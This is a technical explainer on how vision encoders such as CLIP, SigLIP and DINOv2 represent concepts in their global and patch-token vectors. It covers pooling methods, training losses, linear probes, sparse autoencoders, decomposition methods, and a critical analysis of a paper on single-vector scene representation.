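# Concept directions in the global and token-level representations of vision encoders

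## How vision encoders summarise an image, and what a concept direction is

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other software can compare, search or classify. Many of the best-known encoders are vision transformers, which keep one vector for each small square of the image and usually also produce one for the whole image. CLIP (OpenAI, 2021), SigLIP (Google DeepMind, 2023) and DINOv2 (Meta, 2023) all work this way. Developers use such models in image search, multimodal chatbots and robot controllers.

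Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent. In vision encoders, they often look for concept directions, which are directions in the vector space that correspond to something a person would recognise, such as "dog", "wet" or "striped". The dot product of a photograph's vector with a good "wet" direction would measure how wet the scene is, and adding the direction to that vector might make the rest of the system treat a dry scene as wet.

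Researchers can look for concept directions in the whole-image vector or in the many local vectors, and it isn't obvious which should work better. Most training procedures optimise the whole-image vector directly, which is a reason to expect it to be organised. But that vector also has to represent an entire scene, with all its objects and their properties, in several hundred numbers.

### One photograph through a ViT-B/16

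*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which first cuts an image into square patches that do not overlap. ViT-B/16, the "Base" size with patches 16 pixels wide, cuts a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into N = HW/P² = 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches, in a grid of 14 by 14.

Each square holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix maps them to a vector of width D, which is also 768 in the Base size. The network then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the square's place in the grid, to produce a patch token. It places a 197th vector, the class token (often written CLS), before the patch tokens. The class token starts out identical for every image and does not correspond to any square.

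All 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers. With $z_{\ell-1}$ for the tokens that enter layer $\ell$, each layer computes

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell .$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token. The MLP is a small two-layer network that processes every token by itself. Information passes between tokens only in MSA, multi-head self-attention. There each token yields three vectors by linear maps: a query q, a key k and a value v. The network compares the query of token i with the key of every token j, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and gives token i the weighted sum of the values:

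$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(qk^{\top}/\sqrt{D_h}\right).$$

ViT-Base does this in 12 parallel heads of $D_h$ = 64 dimensions each. After the last layer, the class token contains a mixture of information from the whole image. The model normalises this token once more and uses it as the summary of the image.

Patch tokens are called "local" because each starts from one patch, but by the later layers they also contain information from elsewhere in the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far attention reaches at each depth. In the lowest layers, some heads already attended across much of the image while others attended only near their own patch. In the second half of the network, most heads attended widely. A token over grass can therefore contain information about a dog in the opposite corner.

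### Four ways to arrive at one vector

CLIP multiplies the final class token $y$ by a learned matrix $P$, which maps it into a space shared by images and texts. "CLIP's global representation" can mean either $y$ or the projected vector $Py$, and studies differ in which they use. The choice matters less than it may seem, because $w \cdot (Py) = (P^{\top}w) \cdot y$ for any direction $w$ in the shared space, so any dot product with $Py$ can also be computed from $y$. However, if $P$ discards dimensions, some dot products with $y$ cannot be computed from $Py$.

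SigLIP has an attention-pooling head instead. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, kept the architecture of the original SigLIP so that users could swap in the new weights, and they name the component a MAP head. In its simplest form, with one head, it computes

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, W_v x_i, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(q \cdot W_k x_i/\sqrt{d}\right),$$

where the $x_i$ are the final patch tokens and q is a learned query, the same for every image. The weights $a_i$ still change from image to image, because they depend on the tokens. No class token takes part: a 256-pixel image with 16-pixel patches makes a sequence of exactly 256 tokens, one per patch. (CLIP's early convolutional versions also pooled by attention, with a query computed from the average of the local vectors.)

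DINOv2 has no text encoder, so it uses the class token without projecting it into a text space. Its patches are 14×14 pixels, so a 224×224 image gives 256 patch tokens, compared with 196 for a ViT-B/16.

The simplest method is to average the patch tokens, $g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i$. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried this in place of the class token and at first got very poor results because of the learning rate. With a suitable learning rate, the two methods classified images about equally well. But the networks that used averaging were trained with it from the start, so the result does not imply that averaging the patch tokens of an already trained CLIP model gives a vector as good as the one its training optimised.

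Some encoders also have register tokens, which do not correspond to any part of the image. The network can use them to store global information that it would otherwise write over patch tokens. DINOv2 exists in versions with and without registers. DINOv3, Meta's larger successor, has four, so at 224 pixels it handles 201 tokens: 196 patch tokens, a class token and four registers. A study that analyses "all tokens" of such a model needs to state whether this includes the registers.

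### Which vector each loss acts on

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs its training task. The encoders in this literature differ in which of their vectors are used to compute the loss.

| Encoder | Global representation | Loss on the global representation | Loss on patch tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | class token, then linear projection | softmax contrastive | none |
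| SigLIP | attention-pooled patch tokens | pairwise sigmoid | none |
| SigLIP 2 | attention-pooled patch tokens | pairwise sigmoid; self-distillation late in training | captioning decoder; masked prediction late in training |
| DINOv2 | class token | self-distillation; a term that spreads vectors apart | masked self-distillation |
| DINOv3 | class token | as DINOv2 | as DINOv2, then Gram anchoring |

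CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web. For a batch B of such pairs, let $x_i$ be the image vector and $y_i$ the text vector of pair i, both scaled to length one. The softmax contrastive loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right),$$

with a learned scale t. The left term falls when image i fits its own text better than it fits the other texts in the batch. The right term does the same for text i among the images.

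Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced this with a separate yes-or-no problem for every possible pair:

$$-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_i\sum_j \log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other. Nearly all pairs in a large batch are false ones, so the learned bias b starts at −10 to keep them from dominating the first steps. The sigmoid loss did clearly better than softmax with batches below about 16,000 pairs, and the gap closed as batches grew. For concept directions the two losses matter mostly for what they share. In each formula the image appears only as $x_i$, a single vector.

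DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) learns without text by training a student network to match a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's past weights. For the image-level loss, the two networks process different crops of the same image. A small MLP maps each network's class token to scores over a large set of learned prototypes, a softmax turns the scores into distributions $p_s$ (student) and $p_t$ (teacher), and the loss is $-\sum p_t \log p_s$. For the patch-level loss, the student receives the image with some patches masked, while the teacher receives the whole image. The loss $-\sum_i p_{ti}\log p_{si}$ trains the student's output at each masked position $i$ to match the teacher's output at the same position. A third term, KoLeo, pushes the class tokens within a batch away from their nearest neighbours.

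Oquab and colleagues also removed one loss term at a time and retrained the model. Without the patch-level loss, segmentation on the ADE20K dataset fell from 47.1 to 44.2 points of mean intersection over union (mIoU, the overlap of predicted and true regions), while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 85.8 to 85.3%. Without KoLeo, retrieval of photographs of the same landmark fell from 63.9 to 55.6, while segmentation did not change. A loss applied to one kind of token seems to affect mostly that kind.

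SigLIP 2 combines several training objectives, though its name makes it easy to group with SigLIP. In addition to the sigmoid loss, it uses a decoder that reads the tokens before pooling and learns to write captions and locate objects. For the last fifth of training, Tschannen and colleagues also added self-distillation on the pooled vector and masked prediction on individual patches. Findings about SigLIP's patch tokens therefore may not hold for SigLIP 2. Findings about one SigLIP 2 variant may not even hold for another, because the variants that keep an image's original proportions skip the self-distillation and masking.

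The argument for a more orderly global vector is based on the form of the contrastive losses. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, points out that the text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier. Each training batch is then like a classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example of each. Since the loss depends on an image only through dot products, the surest way to lower it is to encode whatever captions mention in a form that a dot product can recover. The loss does not require this of CLIP's patch tokens. Given CLIP's architecture, nothing uses the patch tokens that leave the last layer, and the weights that produce them were trained for the class token and for earlier steps. SigLIP's final patch tokens do affect the loss, but only through the pooled vector.

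This is only an expectation about training, and it has limits. It does not cover concepts that captions rarely mention, such as the weave of a background curtain, and Oquab and colleagues note that captions only approximate the information in an image. It also does not carry over neatly to DINOv2, whose image-level loss reaches the class token through a non-linear MLP and so does not require the token itself to be linearly readable. A linear classifier on the frozen features of the largest DINOv2 model still reaches 86.5% on ImageNet, so the token is largely linearly readable in practice. Linear structure can therefore arise without a loss that directly requires it, which makes it harder to credit the contrastive loss for the linear structure in CLIP.

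Evidence also suggests that class tokens and patch tokens occupy different parts of the space. In *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026) compared them in several DINOv2 variants and a supervised model. The normalisation step before attention reduced the similarity between the class token and patch tokens to around zero or below. In a DINOv2 model, some coordinates were large for one token type and close to zero for the other, especially in deeper layers. A "dog" direction found in the class token therefore may not represent "dog" in a patch token, so a fair comparison requires finding the direction separately for each token type.

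### Concept directions and how to find them

A concept direction is a vector $w$ in representation space along which the presence or degree of a concept changes. The concept score of a representation $x$, which can be a global vector or a single patch token, is the dot product $w \cdot x$. Four families of methods produce $w$.

The simplest takes a set of images with the concept and a set without it, and subtracts the means:

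$$w = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-} .$$

The direction w also includes any other average difference between the two sets. For example, if most of the wet dogs were photographed on beaches, w will partly represent sand.

A linear probe fits a classifier to the same labelled vectors while the encoder stays frozen. With labels $c_i = \pm 1$, logistic regression minimises

$$\sum_i \log\!\left(1+e^{-c_i(w\cdot x_i+\beta)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

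and the fitted w serves as the direction. The historical source is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018. They trained a linear classifier to tell, say, striped images from random ones by the activations of one layer, took the vector perpendicular to the boundary, and measured for how many zebra pictures a small step along it would raise the network's "zebra" output. Their networks were convolutional and their vectors covered a whole layer at once, so TCAV supplied the method but has no bearing on whether global vectors or tokens serve it better.

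A probe and a difference of means can give different directions even on clean data. If the vectors scatter around both means with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has weights $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})$. These point the same way as the difference of means only in special cases, such as when the scatter is equal in all directions. The probe gives less weight to noisy dimensions, which helps it detect the concept. The difference of means is the average shift in the representation between the two sets, which arguably makes it the more natural choice for changing a representation.

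With CLIP or SigLIP, a researcher can skip the labelled images and encode a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". The resulting text vector is the concept direction, and these models use such vectors to classify images without further training. The direction fits only the global image vector, projected or pooled, that training aligned with text. Applying it to a patch token means sending that token through a projection that wasn't trained for patch tokens. Text and image vectors also sit in separate regions of the shared space, a modality gap that *BiCLIP* (2026) reports for both SigLIP and CLIP. A concept also has many possible text directions, because the vector depends on the wording. A bare class name can be ambiguous, and the CLIP paper reports that using better phrasings and averaging over several of them raised accuracy by almost 5 points on average across 36 datasets.

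These methods all start from a concept that someone has named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the vectors alone. Its encoder computes a long list of activations, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the input as a weighted sum of directions $n_j$ from a learned dictionary:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W_e(x-b)+b_e\right),\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,n_j .$$

Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |f_j(x)|$, a reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activation. A common alternative, the Top-K SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained both kinds on CLIP ViT-B/32. They hold every $n_j$ at length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions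 to compensate. One of their dictionaries has 49,152 directions, 64 times the 768 numbers in a token.

Each SAE feature has two vectors. A row of $W_e$ governs when the feature activates, and $n_j$ is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Researchers usually mean $n_j$ by a feature's direction. They label the feature after training, either from the images that activate it most or by comparing it with text vectors, and it may not match a concept anyone would have looked for.

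### What "easier to isolate" can mean

Papers that call a concept well isolated have measured quite different things. Five tests recur, and the later sections keep them apart.

*Separability* is how well the concept score distinguishes images with the concept from images without it. It must be measured on new images, because in 768 dimensions a flat boundary can realise any labelling of up to 769 points in general position. A probe trained on a few hundred photographs will therefore classify those photographs perfectly even if the labels are random. For the same reason, the representations being compared must have the same number of dimensions. Concatenating all 196 patch tokens gives a probe 150,528 numbers per image, so outperforming the class token in that setup is little evidence about directions. Labels also complicate the comparison, because a class token needs one label per image,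 while patch tokens need either one label per patch or a rule for combining 196 scores.

To check whether a concept has the same direction in different contexts, a researcher can find a direction for "wet" once from images of dogs and once from images of streets. They can then measure the angle between the two directions, or test whether the one found from dogs also identifies wet streets.

To measure whether an image activates only a few directions, researchers count the dictionary entries needed to rebuild a vector. This count depends heavily on the penalty λ. In a Top-K SAE, the researcher fixes the count in advance, so comparisons have to use reconstruction error instead.

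*Spatial grounding.* Scoring every patch token gives a 14 by 14 map, which researchers can lay over the object's outline. A global vector gives only a single score, so they have to trace it back through the pooling using attention weights or gradients, and the result depends on the tracing method as well as the vector.

Replacing $x$ with $x+\alpha w$ and running the rest of the system should have a selective effect, changing the output for the concept in question but not for other concepts.

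None of these properties guarantees another. A direction that responds to open water will separate boats from other things in most photo collections, but it will miss a boat on a trailer, and its map will highlight the water around the hull instead of the hull. A direction can also be readable but have no effect, because later computation doesn't use it.

Separability and grounding can move in opposite directions during training. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tracked two large models through a long training run. ImageNet accuracy from the class token rose throughout, but segmentation from the patch tokens began to get worse after about 200,000 steps. In the model with 7 billion parameters, segmentation ended below its early level, while the patch tokens grew steadily more similar to the class token. Improvement in the global vector is therefore not evidence of improvement in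 the patch tokens. Because the two measurements use different tokens and different datasets, however, they can't show that any one direction passed a test of separability and failed a test of grounding.

The remedy was Gram anchoring. It compares the matrix of dot products between all patch tokens of an image with the same matrix from an earlier, better-localised version of the model, and penalises the difference:

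$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}}=\lVert X_S X_S^{\top}-X_G X_G^{\top}\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the rows of $X_S$ and $X_G$ are the current and the earlier patch tokens at length one. Segmentation recovered within 10,000 steps, with only mild effects on most image-level benchmarks. The loss fixes how patch tokens relate to one another and leaves the vectors themselves free to turn, so a concept direction from before the anchoring need not survive it. Even among patch tokens, good properties don't travel together. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested Gram anchoring for two of them, whether a patch token still reveals the look of its pixels and whether it matches the same spot in another view. Anchoring a Base-size model to an older DINO checkpoint clearly improved the matching and had mixed effects on appearance. In the Large size it made appearance easier to read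 in deep layers without a consistent gain in matching.

Sparse features don't necessarily give control over the model's output either. Joseph and colleagues took 12,000 features from an SAE on layer 11 of CLIP, set each in turn to an extreme value on every patch, and recorded how CLIP's probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. Only 1,322 features (11%) passed their threshold for being steerable, though the rest may still be good detectors. The researchers chose the threshold themselves, and they acknowledge that some features may need to act together or may stand for something the vocabulary has no word for. The 11% is therefore better read as the share of features whose separate effect this experiment could detect.

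## What pooling keeps and loses in theory

The average of the patch tokens is the easiest global representation to analyse, because its concept scores follow exactly from those of the tokens. For any direction $w$,

$$w\cdot g \;=\; w\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w\cdot x_i ,$$

so the global score is the average of the token scores. Suppose a patch token scores 1 when its patch shows the concept and 0 when it doesn't. If the concept covers k of N patches, the global score is k/N. With the 196 patches of a ViT-B/16, a dog that fills 20 patches gets a global score of about 0.10, and a ball that fits inside one patch gets 0.005.

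A low score is a problem only because of noise, meaning variation in the score unrelated to the concept. Without noise, multiplying the score by 196 would correct it.

### The average against the maximum

Let every token score vary independently, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.2. Errors in different patches partly cancel, so the average varies by only 0.2/√196 ≈ 0.014. In units of that noise, the signal is

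$$\frac{k/N}{0.2/\sqrt{N}}=\frac{k}{0.2\sqrt{N}}=\frac{k}{2.8}.$$

The dog's global score is 7.1 noise units above zero, compared with 1.4 for a concept in four patches and only 0.4 for the ball. At 0.4, if half the images contain the ball, the best threshold on the global score classifies only about 57% of images correctly.

We can instead keep the 196 token scores and take the largest. In an image without the ball, all 196 scores are noise, and the largest is typically about 0.55. In an image with the ball, the ball's patch scores about 1. A threshold of 0.7 on the maximum classifies about 95% of images correctly.

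Real noise isn't all independent across tokens. Exposure or camera type might shift every token score in an image together, and averaging doesn't reduce that shift. If the shift has a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise in the average rises from 0.014 to √(0.014² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.052. The shift barely affects the maximum, since the noise on a single patch rises only from 0.2 to 0.206.

The average works better than the maximum when the concept is weak but present in every patch, as with haze or a painting style. A signal of 0.05 in every patch gives a global score of 0.05, which is 3.5 times the independent noise. The same signal raises the maximum only from 0.55 to 0.60, while noise alone changes it by about 0.08 from one image to the next.

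| Concept | Signal in the average | In noise units, independent noise only | In noise units, with image-wide noise | Typical maximum (0.55 without the concept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| score 1 in 20 patches | 0.102 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 1.37 |
| score 1 in 4 patches | 0.020 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.21 |
| score 1 in 1 patch | 0.005 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| score 0.05 in all 196 patches | 0.050 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

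Image-wide noise also removes most of the average's advantage on haze, because a shift shared by all patches looks just like a weak concept shared by all patches. Higher resolution helps little, because if the concept keeps the same share f of the image as N grows, the independent noise vanishes but the ratio never exceeds f/0.05.

The example favors the maximum by assuming that the noise is normal and that the right $w$ is already known. But a single outlier token can distort the maximum, and vision transformers without registers produce such tokens. Finding the right $w$ for tokens may also require labels for individual patches.

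The patch with the highest score depends on the concept direction $w$, so no single vector can store the maximum score for every concept. Taking the maximum of each coordinate separately gives one vector, but its dot product with $w$ is generally not the highest token score. Comparing the highest token score with the score of a global vector therefore compares scoring before pooling with scoring after it, and does not show that max pooling makes a better global vector.

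### Attention weights, normalisation and MLPs

Attention pooling, as in SigLIP, replaces the equal weights 1/N with learned weights $a_i$. The global score becomes

$$w\cdot g=\sum_i a_i\,(W_v^{\top}w)\cdot x_i ,$$

a weighted average of token scores along the direction $W_v^{\top}w$. A concept's signal now depends on how much attention its patches receive, and its area matters only through that.

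If the ball's patch gets a weight of 0.3 and the other 195 patches share the rest equally, the ball's signal rises from 0.005 to 0.3. The independent noise also rises, to $0.2\sqrt{\sum a_i^2}\approx 0.061$, because the pooled vector effectively averages fewer tokens. The ball still goes from 0.4 noise units to 4.9. That weight requires a softmax input about 4.4 higher than the other patches', since $e^{4.4}$ is roughly 0.3/0.7 × 195. The same weights reduce the haze from 3.5 noise units to 0.8. Attention pooling can therefore behave like an average or like a maximum, depending on how concentrated the weights are.

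SigLIP pools patches using attention weights that every concept in the image has to share. Its query is fixed after training, so it doesn't adapt to the concept a researcher is looking for. If a head puts 90% of its weight on a dog, the curtain behind the dog gets at most 10%, however many patches the curtain fills. Having several heads with separate weights reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

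Layer normalisation complicates the equality between global and token scores. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $s$, and applies a learned scale and shift. If the network normalises each token and then averages, the equality holds exactly for the normalised tokens. If it averages first, $s$ depends on the whole image. The patches of one image still contribute additively for a given $s$, but the same object can add different amounts to the global score in two images because their backgrounds differ. Scaling the final vector to length one, as CLIP and SigLIP do before comparing it with text, has the same effect.

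An MLP after pooling, like the one in SigLIP's full pooling head, breaks additivity. For example, if a unit outputs max(0, $w\cdot g$ − 0.05), the 20-patch dog gives 0.052 and the four-patch concept gives 0, even though its patches score just as high individually. The MLP can amplify a difference that remains after pooling, but if two images have the same pooled vector, nothing computed from that vector can distinguish them.

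### Tracing a global direction back to patches

CLIP's class token gathers information through attention at every layer and never averages the final patch tokens, so k/N doesn't describe it. However, *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the architecture to derive a way to divide the token's output among patches.

Each layer adds its output to the class token instead of replacing it. The final class token is therefore its starting value plus everything that the attention layers and MLPs added. What an attention layer adds is itself a sum over heads and tokens. Through head $h$ of layer $l$, token $i$ contributes

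$$c_{i,l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}.$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the token as it enters the layer, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the class token's attention weight on it, $W^{l,h}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $P$ is CLIP's final projection. Summing the contributions over layers and heads gives one vector per patch, and the dot product of that vector with $w$ is the patch's share of the global concept score.

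The formula also relates global directions to token directions:

$$w\cdot c_{i,l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\;u^{l,h}\cdot z_i^{l-1},\qquad u^{l,h}=(P\,W^{l,h})^{\top}w .$$

One direction in the global vector corresponds to a separate token direction for each attention head, which makes 64 token directions across the last four layers of a ViT-L/14. A concept may therefore have no single direction in the tokens that supplied it, even if it has one in CLIP's global vector.

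Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms of the sum matter in three OpenCLIP models (open reimplementations of CLIP). When they replaced all the MLPs' direct contributions with their averages over the ImageNet validation set, zero-shot accuracy (classification from text vectors alone) fell by only 1.1 to 3.2 points. When they did the same to the attention layers, accuracy changed little until they reached the last four. They then labelled each late head in ViT-L/14 with text directions that account for much of its variation, and found heads that mostly concern colour, texture, counting or location. When they projected every late head onto its own 60 text directions and replaced everything else with averages, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.8%.

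To test spatial grounding, they scored each patch's contribution against a text such as "An image of a dog" and thresholded the map to separate object from background. On 4,276 ImageNet images with outlined objects, the maps reached an mIoU of 54.5, compared with 43.8 for raw attention weights and 47.5 for the best of the other explanation methods. A patch's contribution is therefore a better guide to the object than the attention it receives. However, all the competing methods also explained the global vector. The experiment included no directions fitted to patch tokens, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better.

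The decomposition counts only direct contributions, so an early layer can shape everything that later heads pass on and still show almost no contribution of its own. The token $z_i^{l-1}$ is also late enough to have mixed with the rest of the image, so a map that highlights the grass may reflect information about the dog. Normalisation adds a smaller caveat, because Gandelsman and colleagues take $s$ from the image under study and fold it into $P$. This keeps the sum exact for that image, but deleting a patch would also change $s$.

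*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extended the method to vision models without a text encoder, including DINO and DINOv2. Its algorithm works backwards through the network from the output, splitting each linear step into the terms it sums and stopping at non-linear steps. It handles class tokens, averaged patch tokens and combinations of them.

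Naming the parts takes more work when the model has no text space. They train one linear map $f_i$ per component so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\,z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_i\lVert f_i^{\top}f_i-I\rVert_F .$$

The second term keeps each map close to a rotation, so a component that varies mostly with shape doesn't turn into one that varies mostly with texture. To check the names, they used a DeiT model trained on ImageNet classes, whose own classifier supplies reference descriptions. On average, 18.5% of a component's ten descriptions matched the reference exactly, compared with 8% when all components shared one map. This is a clear improvement, but still a weak basis for trusting any single name. A concept direction found with labelled images avoids this problem, because its dot product with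 each $c_i$ can be computed in DINOv2's own space.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that concepts rarely belong to a single component. Many components encode the same feature, especially in models trained on ImageNet, and some components of larger models respond clearly only in combination with others. They list as an open problem whether specific directions within a component's contribution correspond to specific properties.

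A weight-based method addresses that problem for CLIP. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, present SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), which uses no images at all. It applies singular value decomposition to each head's matrix, which amounts to writing

$$W z=\sum_j \sigma_j\,(u_j\cdot z)\,v_j .$$

The head projects the token onto $u_j$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_j$, and adds that multiple of $v_j$ to the class token. Each pair thus maps one token direction to one global direction. A head in ViT-L/14 has 64 such pairs, while a token has 1,024 dimensions, so any one head must discard most of what a token contains.

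SITH names a $v_j$ by approximating it as a sum of a few text vectors with positive weights. It picks the texts one at a time, scoring each candidate by its fit to the part of $v_j$ not yet explained plus $\lambda$ times its average similarity to the texts already chosen. One head's strongest output direction came out as a mixture of "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". The reconstructions are imperfect even with 50 texts per vector, but replacing the last attention layer's singular vectors with their reconstructions hardly changed zero-shot accuracy on several datasets.

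Removing individual channels is also somewhat more precise than removing whole heads. Gentile and colleagues tried both on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the background misleads CLIP. Removing background-related heads raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 47.9% to 68.0%, while removing only background-related channels raised it to 70.6%. But the model's weights can't show where in a photograph a concept is, because that depends on the attention weights and on how strongly each token points along $u_j$. Both require running the model on the image.

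### Whether one vector can represent a scene

Even perfect attention leaves a single vector, and Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no such vector can do everything people ask of CLIP. Their argument assumes ideal encoders, free to place every image and text anywhere on a sphere of unit vectors, with cosine similarity as the measure of match. They set four conditions:

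1. An image must be closer to the names of the objects in it than to the names of others, and changing an attribute must move it less than changing the object.
2. A red cube with a blue ball must not get the same vector as a blue cube with a red ball (binding).
3. Different positions and spatial relations must give different vectors, and images that share a position or relation must be closer than images that don't.
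4. "Not a dog" must be far from dogs, and "not a dog" and "not a chair" must be closer to each other than "dog" and "chair" are.

They conclude that a space which meets the first condition can't meet any of the others.

The proof for binding has two steps. Write $\mathbf{i}(x)$ for the ideal image vector of object $x$. For a picture of objects 1 and 2, Kang and colleagues choose the unit vector that maximises its similarity to $\mathbf{i}(x^1)$ and $\mathbf{i}(x^2)$ minus its summed similarity to all other objects. If all the object vectors add up to about zero, the best choice is the sum $\mathbf{i}(x^1)+\mathbf{i}(x^2)$, scaled to length one. Next, since an attribute should move an image only slightly, they write a red cube as $(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{i}(\text{cube})+p\,\mathbf{t}(\text{red})$, where $\mathbf{t}$ is a text vector and $p$ is the same for cubes and balls. Adding the two objects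 gives

$$(1-\delta)\big[\mathbf{i}(\text{cube})+\mathbf{i}(\text{ball})\big]+p\,\mathbf{t}(\text{red})+q\,\mathbf{t}(\text{blue})$$

up to length. Swapping the colours gives the same expression.

The algebra of the second step is right, but the four conditions don't imply that no suitable space exists. The first condition is a set of inequalities, which many vectors satisfy. The proof instead requires the one vector that maximises a particular objective, and then assumes that colour adds the same vector to every object.

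A small construction shows how much these additions matter. Let $s$ be the shared sum above, scaled to length one, and let $b$ be a unit vector orthogonal to $s$ and to every concept vector. The image of the red cube with the blue ball and its caption both get the vector $\sqrt{0.96}\,s+0.2\,b$, and the swapped scene and its caption both get $\sqrt{0.96}\,s-0.2\,b$. Each image now has a similarity of 1 with its own caption and 0.92 with the wrong one, and the objects are as recognisable as before. One vector can therefore support both binding and object recognition under cosine similarity. The definitions in *Is CLIP ideal?* already require different images to have different vectors, so the equality it derives contradicts those definitions.

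Kang and colleagues defend the attribute assumption by adding random noise to the vectors, and report that the two scenes still have a similarity of about 1. But condition 2 requires only a similarity below 1. Random noise is also a poor substitute for a term that would preserve binding, because such a term would depend systematically on which colour goes with which object.

The first step also has a gap, because random unit vectors don't add up to zero. A thousand of them typically add up to a vector of length about 32, which would far outweigh the contribution of the two objects in the picture. The step works if the vectors are arranged to cancel, as in a regular simplex, or if the objective subtracts the average similarity to other objects instead of the total. Changing the objective is an easy fix, but it again makes the result depend on the choice of objective.

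The proof for spatial relations rests on a similar choice. It uses three images, where image 1 shares its object positions with image 2 and its left-right relation with image 3. The objective rewards matching captions and penalises non-matching ones equally. This forces images 2 and 3 to deviate in exactly opposite directions from the vector they share, so image 1 can't be close to both. The conflict disappears if non-matching captions contribute nothing to the objective and the captions' vectors are at right angles. For negation, the objective makes "not a dog" the exact opposite of "dog". Giving all negated texts a common component would satisfy the condition.

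If an encoder represents a scene as a sum of object vectors and attribute vectors, and the attribute vectors don't depend on the object, then the sum doesn't record which attribute belongs to which object, and no probe or learned scorer can recover that pairing from it. This result doesn't depend on cosine similarity or text, so it applies equally to DINOv2's class token and to averaged patch tokens, provided they are additive in this way. An average loses the pairing if each patch token is only the sum of a "red" vector and a "cube" vector, and keeps some of it if the token has a component specific to red cubes. The formal results about captions and negation have no counterpart in an encoder without text.

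Giving every pairing of 1,000 objects with 100 attributes its own direction would require 100,000 directions, but the shared space of CLIP's Base models has only 512 dimensions. The directions would have to overlap, so a global vector might represent common pairings well and rare ones badly. Binding experiments are needed to test whether actual encoders have components for specific pairings.

In one measurement of crowding, Kang and colleagues took photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with labelled objects, and averaged CLIP's similarity between each image and the names of the objects in it. The similarity fell as the number of objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, the photographs were no more similar to their own labels than images of random noise were.

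A decline is expected if the global representation is a sum of object vectors. The normalised sum of m orthogonal unit vectors has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{m}$ with each of them, or 0.35 for eight. But objects in crowded scenes also tend to be smaller, so the measurement doesn't separate the effect of more objects from the dilution of small ones. Comparing scores with those of noise images is also an odd way to test whether CLIP can find the objects in a scene. In a photograph of a crowded kitchen, CLIP has to score "kettle" above "giraffe", and it could do so even if both scores were below those for noise images.

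Their proposed remedy keeps the tokens. They compare every text token with every image token, including the class token, and train a small convolutional network on the resulting table of similarities, with fixed random rows in place of words like "left of". Trained on synthetic images, the network scored 62.6% on WhatsUp, a test of object positions where chance is 25%. An MLP trained on the same data, but given only the global image and text vectors, scored 25.4%. This suggests that positions are far easier to read from the tokens, as expected, since the table's layout already shows where each patch is. The choice of scorer also matters a lot. A small transformer given the same kind of table scored 29.4%, and the convolutional network without the fixed rows scored 48.6%.

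The tables also show that words for an object tended to have *low* similarity with the patches that contained it, which is a problem for anyone who applies CLIP's text directions to patch tokens. Kang and colleagues didn't correct this inversion and let their network learn to use it, but a researcher who took the highest-scoring patch as the object's location would often choose a patch of background.

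## Concept directions measured with labelled images

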